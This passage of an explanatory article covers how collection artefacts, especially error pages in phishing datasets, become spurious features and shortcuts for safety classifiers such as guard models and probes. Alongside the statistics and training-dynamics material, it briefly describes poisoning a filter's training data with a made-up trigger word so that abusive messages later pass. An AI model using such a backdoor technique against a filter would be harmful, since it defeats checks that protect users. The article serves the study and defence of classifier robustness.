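# Inspecting training data for safety classifiers: how error pages and other collection artefacts become spurious features

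## What is a spurious feature, and why can a classifier with high test accuracy depend on one?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, images, audio or web pages as harmful or harmless, genuine or fake, permitted or not. Its developers collect examples, label them, and run a training algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. If the harmful examples came from one source and the harmless ones from another, traces of those sources may predict the labels as well as the harm itself does, and the algorithm cannot determine from the labels alone which of the two the developers meant it to use.

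Several kinds of system fall under the term:

- Phishing detectors judge whether a web page imitates a trusted site in order to steal passwords or card numbers.
- Detectors of generated content judge whether a text, picture or recording is the product of a generative model.
- Guard models screen the prompts that users send to a language model, or the responses it gives. One example is *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, which checks prompts before the language model answers.
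- Probes are small classifiers, usually linear, that take as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.
- Filters for pretraining data remove harmful documents from the text on which a language model will later train.

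### Training and scoring

In *PhreshPhish*, for example, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected about 617,000 web pages, each labelled "phishing" or "benign", and trained several detectors on them. The simplest is linear. It turns a page into a list of features, measurable properties such as the length of the web address, the number of elements in the page's code, or whether the page contains a certain short string of characters. It then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until phishing pages tend to score high and benign pages low, and the detector classifies a page as phishing if its score is above a threshold. Larger neural networks take in the raw text and form their own features during training, so there is no list of features to inspect.

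Developers also want to know how well the rule works on examples outside the training set. They commonly use a random held-out test, in which they shuffle the labelled examples, set some aside, train on the rest, and score the finished classifier on those set aside. This test is good at catching one fault, memorisation, because a classifier that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on new ones.

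Suppose the test set holds 1,000 pages and 100 of them are phishing, so the base rate (the share of pages that are phishing) is 10%. The detector flags 90 of the phishing pages and 9 of the 900 genuine ones. Its recall, the share of phishing pages it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine pages it flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged pages that are phishing, is 90 out of 99, or 91%. Its accuracy, the share of all pages it labels correctly, is 98.1%. Developers of guard models use the same measures. The smaller of the two *HaloGuard 1.0* models wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven benchmarks, so its average recall is 90.5%.

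Precision depends on the base rate, and the other two rates do not. The relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If the same detector runs on traffic in which one page in a thousand is phishing, its precision drops from 91% to about 8%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Dalton and colleagues measured this effect on their own models. At 90% recall, their best model had a precision of 97% when 24% of the pages were phishing and 9% when 0.05% were. Precision can therefore fall in use even when a detector doesn't rely on a shortcut, so a fall in precision is weak evidence of one unless the base rate stayed the same.

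All of these figures also depend on the threshold, unlike AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two phishing pages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine pages score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the phishing page scores higher in five of the six possible phishing-genuine pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

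### Artefacts, spurious features and shortcuts

An artefact is a trace in the data of how someone collected, generated or processed it, and is not part of the concept the classifier is meant to learn. Examples include watermarks, file formats and lines of code added by scraping software. An artefact that occurs equally often under both labels does not help predict the label and does little damage. An artefact that occurs more often under one label is a spurious feature, meaning a property that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so where the classifier will be used. If a trained classifier has learned a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, that rule is called a shortcut.

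Spurious features can come from the world as well as from how the data was collected. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the difference with photographs of birds. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so a watery background predicts "waterbird" in any representative sample. The survey calls this correlation world-induced. If only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature, the correlation is sampling-induced and doesn't exist outside the dataset. Collection artefacts are of this second kind. The survey also notes that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's shape would be spurious.

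In real data, it can be hard to tell whether a feature is spurious. In the dataset of Dalton and colleagues, the path of a web address (the part after the domain name) has a median length of 1 character for phishing pages and 29 for genuine ones. These figures alone are not enough to explain the gap. Phishers may prefer short addresses, but the gap could equally come from how the addresses were collected, since the genuine ones came largely from the browsing records of ordinary users, who click deep into sites, and the phishing ones came from lists of reported sites.

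A correlation in the data also does not show that a given classifier depends on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. They took ten surface features with associations of this kind, edited them out of examples while preserving the meaning, and recorded whether the predictions changed. BERT, a pretrained language model they had trained further on MNLI, depended on nine of the ten features. RoBERTa, a closely related model with the same training data, depended on six. Using the same procedure on a sentiment task, they found no feature that the model depended on.

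*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers that recognised horses, cars and other objects in a standard photo collection with excellent test accuracy. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in a corner, which had gone unnoticed among nearly 10,000 images. One classifier, built with an older technique called Fisher vectors, relied on the tag. When the researchers cut it out, the "horse" score fell sharply, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". This was an insertion test, which changes the suspected artefact and keeps the rest of the example fixed. The second classifier, a deep neural network, hardly reacted to the loss of the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the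 picture.

### Why the random held-out test misses it

An invented set of ten pages illustrates the problem. Pages 1 to 5 are phishing and came from an archive whose software writes "saved copy" on the first line of every file. Pages 6 to 10 are genuine and came from a crawler that adds nothing. Each phishing page has a form that sends the visitor's password to a stranger's server, and no genuine page has one. Two rules therefore fit all ten labels: "phishing if the form sends the password to a stranger" and "phishing if the first line reads 'saved copy'".

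If we shuffle the ten pages, train on six and test on the other four, the "saved copy" rule gets all four test pages right in every one of the 210 possible splits. Shuffling leaves each comment attached to its label, so the artefact is in both sets. Ten thousand pages from the same two sources would give the same result. Changing the metric would not help either, because precision, recall and AUC are also perfect.

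When the detector runs in a browser, it sees live pages, which don't have the comment. The "saved copy" rule therefore misses every phishing page, so its recall is zero, although its accuracy is still 99% if 1% of the pages are phishing. Real artefacts seldom match the labels perfectly, but they don't have to for a rule based on them to score well. If the archive's software had skipped page 5, the rule would still have been right on nine pages out of ten. In real phishing data, an error page can be the same kind of artefact as the comment. For example, a scraper may have stored a page titled "404 Not Found" after the phishing page was gone.

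*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) reports a small experiment with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the objects appeared in other positions. At least three rules would have worked on the first test: classifying by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only testing on pictures that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish these rules. This is why leave-one-dataset-out tests score a classifier on a source that contributed nothing to its training.

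The same paper describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was far more common at some hospitals than others. How far performance falls on new data depends on how much of the intended concept the classifier learned alongside the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that, at worst, a model that is accurate on average does no better than guessing where the spurious correlation is absent or reversed.

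A classifier's accuracy can drop on unfamiliar data even if it doesn't depend on a spurious feature. Kramár and colleagues chose test sets that all differed from their training data, and found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A random held-out test on short prompts would have missed this weakness. But the probes may have done poorly only because a few harmful words get diluted in a long text, with no spurious feature involved.

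### Label errors, leakage and poisoning

Other faults in training data can look similar but need different repairs. A label error is an example filed under the wrong class. For instance, someone reports a bank's real login page as phishing, and the dataset keeps the mistaken label. Every label in the invented set above is correct, so a team that rechecked all ten would find nothing to fix.

Train-test leakage means that information about the test examples reaches the classifier during training. Many phishing sites come from ready-made kits, so two of them may be near copies. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the classifier can label the test page correctly by recognising the copy. Dalton and colleagues guard against this by testing only on pages collected later than the training pages and discarding test pages that closely resemble a training page. Neither step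 would help with the "saved copy" comment as long as the archive's software kept adding it.

An attacker might poison a dataset by adding fifty harmless messages that contain a made-up word, then later use the same word in abusive messages so that the filter lets them through. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats poisoning as the intentional counterpart of an accidental spurious correlation. A classifier can learn either as a shortcut, but a poisoner chooses the feature and has a reason to hide it.

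### Clever Hans and the tanks

Researchers often call shortcut learning the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that tapped out answers to sums in Germany in the early 1900s. In tests reported in *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them. The horse tapped the right number 98% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 8% when nobody present did. When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of trials if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Testing him on new sums would never have revealed this as long as he could see a questioner who knew the answer. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, cites a similar finding that some classifiers of COVID-19 in chest X-rays did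 just as well with the lungs covered.

The other story people tell is probably a legend. In it, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network passed a test on held-out pictures but failed on new ones, because the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The writer Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the number of photographs and which pictures were sunny. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in the early 1960s that a tank-spotting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his guess. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did build a tank recogniser in those years, but neither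 their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention such a failure.

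## How do error pages enter a labelled dataset and line up with one label?

Phishing datasets are public, so anyone can count the artefacts in them. Dalton and colleagues did this for two widely available datasets and found thousands of files with titles such as "404 Not Found", most of them labelled "phishing".

Error pages end up among the phishing examples because people report addresses rather than page contents. Volunteers and companies send suspicious addresses to shared lists such as PhishTank or the eCrime eXchange of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG). A research team downloads the list and runs a scraper, a program that requests each address and saves whatever comes back. Suppose a fake bank login goes up on Monday morning, a user reports it at noon, and the hosting company deletes it at five. On Tuesday the scraper requests the address, receives a page titled "Account Suspended",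 and saves it in the folder for phishing pages. The phishing label was correct for the address on Monday, but it is wrong for the saved text, and a detector trained on page text will learn from that text.

### What a scraper saves instead of the page

Dalton and colleagues list six common ways for a scrape to fail:

- Takedown notice: the host has removed the page and shows a standard "page removed" banner in its place.
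- Cloaking: the phisher's server shows the fake login only to likely victims, judging by their IP address or browser, and sends everyone else to a harmless or unrelated page.
- CAPTCHA: the site demands a puzzle that an automated visitor can't solve. Mostly legitimate sites do this, but phishers increasingly use CAPTCHAs to keep scanners out.
- JavaScript-heavy page: code builds the content after the page has loaded, so a simple scraper saves a nearly empty frame.
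- HTTP error: the server answers with an error code, such as 404 (Not Found), 403 (Forbidden) or 500 (Internal Server Error).
- Geographic or IP block: the site refuses visitors from some regions or known scrapers, or shows them something else.

Their examples also include link-shortening services that block the onward link, and domain names that no longer lead to any server.

The damage depends on which page the scraper saves. Cloaking may redirect it to the real bank's site, so that a genuine login page is labelled "phishing". This error makes the concept harder to learn, but it doesn't create an easy substitute for it, because genuine login pages also occur under the other label. A host's takedown notice, however, has the same few words on every page where it appears. If those pages are mostly in one class, the words become a spurious feature.

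The label that an error string predicts depends on the mix of failures in each collection route. CAPTCHAs affect legitimate pages more than phishing pages, so a dataset with many CAPTCHA screens could contain a string that predicts "benign". The main cause of failure for phishing pages is that they disappear quickly.

### Why phishing pages fail more often

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, followed 286,237 phishing addresses from the APWG's list and revisited each one every 30 minutes until it stopped responding. Half of the sites were gone within 5.46 hours, but the mean lifetime was 54 hours because some stayed up for weeks. Sites that imitated the US Postal Service had a median lifetime of 1.76 hours.

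Phishing pages disappeared more slowly in a study by Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky. In the summer of 2021, its analysts checked 5,310 links every two hours for 30 days after Kaspersky's software first flagged them. About a third were inactive after a day, half after 94 hours, and 71% by the end of the month. The two studies' medians are far apart, and the studies differ in their sources, years and starting points. On either estimate, more than half of the phishing pages on a week-old list will be gone when a team crawls it.

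A site can be down before it is labelled. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use, listed only 18.4% of the sites that Lee and colleagues tracked, and about 84% of those listings came after the site had gone down. A researcher who visited addresses as soon as they appeared on such a list would still collect mostly dead pages.

Many dead sites leave no page at all. In a subset of 90,356 phishing domains, Lee and colleagues found that 67% ended with a DNS failure (the domain name no longer led to a server), 27% with a "page not found" error and 5% with a timeout. Adding up the categories in the Securelist data gives similar results, with 16% of dead links ending in a "page not found" message or a 404 error, and 14% in a notice from the hosting company such as "account blocked" or "website under reconstruction". So roughly 30% of dead phishing pages leave readable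 text behind, and a team that drops every address that doesn't answer will still have these error pages and notices in its dataset.

The error message depends on how the phisher obtained the hosting. When phishers hide a page in a folder on a hacked website, the owner eventually deletes the file but keeps the rest of the site up, so the address returns "not found". Of the 609 links that ended this way in the Securelist data, 592 had been in a folder and 17 at the root of a site. Pages on hosting services more often ended with a notice from the host. An error message can therefore indicate the kind of phishing campaign, as well as that the scraper arrived after the page was removed.

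Legitimate pages have no comparable reason to vanish, and Dalton and colleagues note that they stay fresh for longer. Many teams take them from rankings of popular sites. Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020), in *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection*, took legitimate pages from the Alexa ranking and the search engine Yandex, and phishing pages from PhishTank and OpenPhish. They discarded dead addresses, then saved the structure of every remaining page so that later users wouldn't have to fetch it again.

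Many old datasets hold only addresses, so errors can enter when researchers fetch the pages again. Marchal, Saari and colleagues (2015) warned in *Know Your Phish* that a phishing domain may be parked or empty soon after its short working life, and that crawling a list of labelled addresses often gives noisy data that someone must check by hand. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveyed 50 websites drawn at random from datasets of fraudulent text messages and found that nearly all of them were now benign. It also mentions sinkholes, harmless servers to which security companies redirect a malicious domain's traffic. A researcher who visits the address later may save the sinkhole page and take it for the attack.

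Visiting reported addresses quickly helps, but Dalton and colleagues write that scrape failures were still common when they visited each one within minutes, using full Chrome browsers with varied IP addresses and browser identities. They had to remove the failures afterwards. They also acknowledge that the phishing pages they captured may be easier to scrape, and therefore easier to detect, than those they missed.

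### Error pages that report success

A scraper can guard against error pages by checking the status code, the three-digit number that a server sends with every reply. A code of 200 means success, and codes in the 400s and 500s mean that something went wrong, so the scraper can keep only replies with a code of 200.

Checking the status code misses soft 404s. Google's guide for site owners describes a soft 404 as a page that tells the visitor it doesn't exist but returns a 200, the code for success. Google also counts some empty pages as soft 404s. The causes it lists include a broken database connection, an internal search with no results and a JavaScript file that didn't load. A host's "account suspended" notice also passes the check if it arrives with a 200.

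Bar-Yossef and colleagues introduced the term "soft 404", as *Impact of URI Canonicalization on Memento Count* (2017) notes, along with a method for detecting these pages. *An Evaluation of Link Neighborhood Lexical Signatures to Rediscover Missing Web Pages* (2011) uses a version of that method. The program requests both the original address and an altered one that almost certainly points to nothing. If the server answers the altered address with a proper error code, it reports missing pages correctly, and the original page is probably real. If the server returns a page with a 200 status instead, the program compares the two pages' texts and counts the original as a soft 404 when both of its similarity scores exceed 0.9. In that study, 0.36% of the pages were soft 404s and 3.25% failed with an ordinary error code, so a filter on status codes would have missed about one failure in ten.

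The method works only if the server still responds. If a dataset contains only addresses and saved page text, nobody can repeat the request under the original conditions, and the page's title or wording may be the only remaining evidence of an error.

Web archives can return a 200 status for a stored error page. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) reports that in 2018 one archive returned a 200 for old captures of a White House page that was really a stored "403 Forbidden" and an Amazon page that was really a stored "503 Service Unavailable". The 200 meant that the archive's replay software had found the stored file. If one class of a dataset comes from such an archive and the other from the live web, the two classes will have different rates of hidden error pages, even if both pass through the same filter.

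Error messages appeared on 4.5% of the 10,000 archived web pages that crowdworkers annotated for *A Dataset for Content Error Detection in Web Archives* (Kiesel, Hubricht and colleagues, 2019). CAPTCHAs appeared on 0.8% and loading indicators on 0.5%. Counting pop-ups and pages that were largely advertisements, about 10% had some fault of this kind. The pages came from *Webis-Web-Archive-17* (2017), a sample of popular and obscure pages listed in Common Crawl, a large public crawl of the web. The annotators judged how each page looked, and the released annotations, *Webis-Web-Errors-19*, grade error messages by prominence, so the 4.5% should include soft 404s.

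At the same rate in both classes, error pages would do little harm. The phishing datasets are far from that.

### Counting the error titles

Dalton and colleagues audited two datasets. One comes from *An effective detection approach for phishing websites using URL and HTML features* (Aljofey, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), and the other, Crawling2024, is on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Dalton and colleagues first automatically removed pages whose titles contained any of 15 words or phrases, including "404", "found", "forbidden", "suspended" and "just a moment". A person then inspected samples of the remaining pages.

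| Dataset and label | Pages | Bad title | Share with bad title | Rejected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aljofey, phishing | 27,280 | 12,715 | 46.6% | 65.5% |
| Aljofey, benign | 32,972 | 5,018 | 15.2% | 35.6% |
| Crawling2024, phishing | 26,687 | 6,322 | 23.7% | 43.8% |
| Crawling2024, benign | 29,428 | 665 | 2.3% | 14.6% |

Nearly half of the phishing pages in the Aljofey set have a bad title, three times the share among its benign pages. That is also about ten times the rate of error messages in the general archive, although the two counts use different methods. Crawling2024 has fewer bad titles overall, but they are 10.5 times as common among phishing pages as among benign ones.

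In the table, 71.7% of pages with a bad title in the Aljofey set are labelled "phishing" (12,715 of 17,733), as are 90.5% of those in Crawling2024 (6,322 of 6,987). Phishing pages make up only 45.3% and 47.6% of the two sets overall.

A rule that labels every page with a bad title as phishing and every other page as benign would be right on 67.5% of the Aljofey pages and 62.5% of the Crawling2024 pages, compared with 54.7% and 52.4% for labelling every page benign. The rule is a poor detector, but it gains 10 to 13 percentage points without using any information about phishing.

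The keyword list is crude and can both remove working pages and miss error pages. If the filter matches parts of words, "found" would also match "Foundation" and remove a charity's home page. Such mistakes are probably more common among benign pages, in which case the real contrast is larger than the table shows. The list also misses titles such as "Account blocked", which contains none of the 15 words, and it is in English except for "encontrada", which catches Portuguese and Spanish titles.

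The total rejection rates need more caution. One person spent about an hour on each dataset, covering 60 groups of similar pages and 50 groups of pages with the same title. The inspector looked at one page from each group and applied the verdict to its close neighbours. Much of each dataset went uninspected, so the totals omit any faults there. Dalton and colleagues estimate that a complete cleaning would leave only about 3,242 phishing pages in the Aljofey set, 12% of the original number, and about 8,400 in Crawling2024. This estimate seems too pessimistic because it extrapolates from the observed rejection rates. The team inspected the largest groups first, and error pages built from one template form large groups, so the remaining pages are probably cleaner than those they checked.

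The same procedure rejected only about 0.5% of *PhreshPhish* itself. The team acknowledges that this isn't an independent comparison, because they had already cleaned their dataset in the same way.

Among the Aljofey pages that had survived the automatic stage, hand inspection removed 26% of the phishing pages and 21% of the benign ones, a much smaller gap than for error titles. For Crawling2024, the figures were 21% and 12%. But missing content followed the label closely in Crawling2024. Files without any HTML made up 5.3% of its phishing class and 0.35% of its benign class, so an empty file there predicts "phishing" even more strongly than an error title does.

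### What the cue would be worth in use

Both datasets are close to half phishing, but phishing makes up a far smaller share of real traffic. The lowest base rate in the *PhreshPhish* benchmarks is 0.05%, or one phishing page in 2,000.

At this rate, a million pages include 500 phishing pages and 999,500 benign ones. If bad titles stay as common in each class as they are in Crawling2024, 118 of the phishing pages (23.7%) and about 22,600 of the benign pages (2.3%) have one. A page with a bad title then has about a 0.5% chance of being phishing (118 out of roughly 22,700), compared with 90.5% in the dataset. The cue still multiplies the odds of phishing by 10.5, but the starting odds are now 1 to 1,999. With the weaker contrast between classes in the Aljofey set, the chance is about 0.15%.

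Even this is too generous, because a detector in a browser checks a page when somebody opens it. A live phishing page shows a login form rather than "404 Not Found", and one that the host has taken down can no longer steal passwords. Pages that can still do harm should therefore almost never have the error title, while ordinary broken links will keep producing it every day, so nearly every alarm it triggers would be false.

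For a company that revisits reported addresses to maintain a blocklist, however, an error page is some evidence of phishing, though weak. It may mean that a phishing site was there recently, or that a cloaked site has detected the scanner.

### Whether any classifier used it

The audit shows that the error string would help a classifier fit the training labels, but not that any classifier relied on it. Dalton and colleagues trained their detectors only on their own cleaned data, so their results can't show whether one did. No published phishing study appears to have trained a detector on one of the two contaminated sets and then tested it by inserting the error text. How much weight a classifier would give such a string depends on training, which the next section covers.

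Aljofey and colleagues report a dataset of 27,280 phishing and 32,972 benign pages, the same numbers the audit started from, and an accuracy of 96.76% with a false positive rate of 1.39%. Their classifier uses each page's web address, its text, and a set of counts and ratios describing its links and forms. Their software first strips numbers from the text, which would delete "404", but it keeps words, so "not found" and "forbidden" could still have reached the classifier in some form.

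The published false positive rate is too low for the classifier to have relied on the presence of error text alone. If it had labelled every page with a bad title as phishing, it would have wrongly flagged 15.2% of the benign pages, eleven times the published figure. Provided that the test pages were a fair sample of the dataset, it must have classified at least nine in ten of the benign error pages correctly. It must have used something else to separate them from the phishing error pages, most likely the web address, or perhaps differences between the error templates of different hosts. The error text may still have raised the score of every page that contained it.

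Error pages could also have influenced the classifier through features that look sensible. Aljofey and colleagues count the links on a page, reasoning that phishers often build a single login page with few or no links, and in their data the benign pages do have more links. But a bare error page also has few or no links, and nearly half of their phishing pages have a bad title. The scraper may therefore have caused some of the difference they attribute to phishers, though probably not all of it. In *PhreshPhish*, even after cleaning, the median phishing page is only about 35,000 characters long, against 250,000 for the median benign page, so phishing pages seem to be sparser even when they are not error pages. A link count learned from the Aljofey set would mix the two effects, and checking the classifier's features for suspicious strings would not reveal the problem.

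## Why does a classifier learn the artefact instead of the concept?

The simplest detector that could pick up an error title is a logistic regression with one feature, x, which is 1 if a page has a bad title such as "404 Not Found" and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes a score, b + wx, where w is the weight of the title and b is a constant, and turns it into a probability of phishing:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx)).

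The score is the log odds of phishing, meaning the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

### The weight of an error title

Training chooses b and w to minimise the log loss, or cross-entropy. Each phishing page adds −ln p to the loss and each benign page adds −ln(1 − p). Let y be 1 for a phishing page and 0 for a benign one. The slope of the loss with respect to w is then the sum of p − y over the pages with a bad title, and the slope with respect to b is the same sum over all pages. Both sums are zero at the minimum. The predicted probability therefore equals the observed share of phishing among pages with a bad title, and likewise among pages without one. So b is the log odds of phishing without a bad title, b + w is the log odds with one, and the weight is the difference:

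w = ln [(phishing with bad title / benign with bad title) / (phishing without / benign without)].

The weight w is the log odds ratio. Dalton and colleagues counted 12,715 phishing and 5,018 benign pages with a bad title in the Aljofey set, which gives phishing odds of 2.53. The odds among the other pages are 14,565 to 27,954, or 0.52. The ratio is 4.86, so w is about 1.6. In Crawling2024 the odds are 9.5 and 0.71, the ratio is 13.4, and w is about 2.6. A weight of 2.6 moves a page from a 50% to a 93% probability of phishing.

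Adding more benign pages of the same kind would not reduce the weight, because it would divide both odds by the same number, which changes b but not w. If no benign page has the artefact, as with the invented "saved copy" comment, the odds ratio is infinite. The loss then keeps falling as w grows, so the final weight depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights.

### Adding a harder feature

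A real detector also uses other features, and the weight it gives the title depends on how much they already explain. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes every weight a little at a time, in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight changes. If two features coincide on every training page, it gives more weight to the one it learns faster.

Suppose that "title" and "form" are both +1 on phishing pages and −1 on benign ones. The detector has the title as a direct input, but has to work out in two steps where the form sends the password. Its score is

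score = u × title + a × c × form,

where u starts at 0, and a and c start at 0.01. The slope for a is proportional to c, and the slope for c is proportional to a, so at first both move a hundred times more slowly than u. For very small steps, the solution is a × c = 0.0001 × e^(2u). When u has reached 4, the product a × c is only 0.3.

By then the detector labels its training pages correctly with 98.7% confidence. The remaining error, which drives all further learning, is about one thirty-seventh of its starting value. A phishing page without the error title now scores −4 + 0.3 = −3.7, and the detector calls it benign with 97.6% confidence. Enough further training would raise a × c above u, but the training loss would give a developer little reason to continue.

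*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs in which light intensity identified the class. The network did not learn whiskers or body shapes, although they were still visible in the pictures. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved a version of the effect for two features under cross-entropy loss and illustrated it with points on a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a small network used both axes. After a slight shift allowed a straight line to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis, and neither longer training nor several standard ways of preventing overfitting changed that.

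### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation is one explanation for simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. One piece separated the classes along their simple feature, but the classes alternated in five or seven bands along their complex features, so a classifier needed several pieces to separate them.

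In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and as many as 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features made no difference to the predictions, while scrambling the simple one lowered accuracy to chance. In an image version, the researchers placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

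The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex features were always right, yet the networks used only the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. They scored 98% to almost 100% on the training data, so they had probably memorised the exceptions. Without the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% on new data, so they were able to learn the complex features.

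Real artefacts rarely cover a whole class, which makes the outcome less extreme. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features keep some of their influence when the simple feature works only for certain subgroups. It compares the result to a decision tree with several splits, whereas the networks of Shah and colleagues resembled a tree with one. Error titles are a simple feature of this kind, because more than half of the phishing pages in each audited set lack them. A detector has to learn something else to label those pages, and it could end up with a crude rule for error pages and a better one for the rest.

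### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work often mixed. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input, for instance because it is large, appears many times or needs little processing. The log odds ratio measures only predictivity.

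In one study, researchers built artificial datasets with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most as reliable, and varied how strongly each affected the input. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but its signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. Deeper networks showed more of this excess reliance, and linear models showed almost none. In an image test, the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, and a standard network relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable.

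Their theory covers a very wide network with one hidden layer and makes several simplifying assumptions. It predicts that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the strength of the signal and μ grows with predictivity. For a feature that is right 90% of the time, μ is 1.28, and for one that is right 70% of the time, it is 0.52. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's signal is more than about 2.4 times as strong.

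An error title probably has low predictivity (it is a weak guide to the correct label) and high availability (a classifier can extract it easily). The title is a short, fixed string in a standard place, whereas to check where a form sends a password, the classifier must compare addresses from different parts of the page's code.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that linear models escape the bias. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel splits what a network learns into separate directions, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. In the simplest case, the error along a direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times the concept's, then when the error along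 the shortcut has fallen to 1% of its starting value, 63% of the error along the concept remains.

The shortcut can also dominate after training has finished. Suppose the examples form clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another. In a linear network trained with squared error, the final weight along the direction of a cluster is

πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If v is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. A linear network therefore leans on the majority, where the shortcut works, when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as they do in real data. The theory of Hermann and colleagues assumed very little variation, which may explain why it found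 no bias in linear networks.

### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. A complicated rule costs more bits to state, but each example may then need fewer bits of correction. The concept becomes the better choice when the number of examples exceeds

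N = (extra bits needed to state the concept) / (bits saved per example).

If the concept takes 2,000 more bits to state than the artefact but saves 0.1 bits per page, the classifier switches to the concept at 20,000 pages. If the artefact predicts the labels just as well, the concept saves nothing and the classifier never switches. More pages from the same two sources therefore help only when the concept predicts the labels better than the artefact does.

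More data can also make the problem worse, because a classifier trained on a large dataset may learn complicated traces of the data's sources that it would not learn from a small one. To test this, Marty and colleagues used handwritten digits with a colour that partly predicted the label and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The colour was easy to learn, but using the watermarks required memorising the whole bank. As the training set grew, networks changed which features they used, in the order that the theory predicted. By the same reasoning, a phishing detector trained on a few thousand pages may learn only that "not found" suggests phishing, while one trained on millions could learn the error templates of individual hosts.

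### Contests between text features

Most of these experiments used images or artificial numbers. A study posted online in August 2026 tested which of two text features a classifier learns when both predict the label, and included several features that safety classifiers are supposed to detect. In one test, every training passage in class X was code with Spanish text and every passage in class Y was English prose. The classifier then labelled Spanish prose and English code. If it put the Spanish prose in X and the English code in Y, it had learned the language rather than the presence of code.

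The study used 37 yes-or-no features, which gave 663 workable pairs. Each pair was tested in both orientations, making 1,326 contests. For example, Spanish was paired with code in one contest and with prose in the other. One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. The classifiers were built from Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, either by training all its weights further (fine-tuning) or by training a probe on its activations. The main probe used the average of the activations across all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage.

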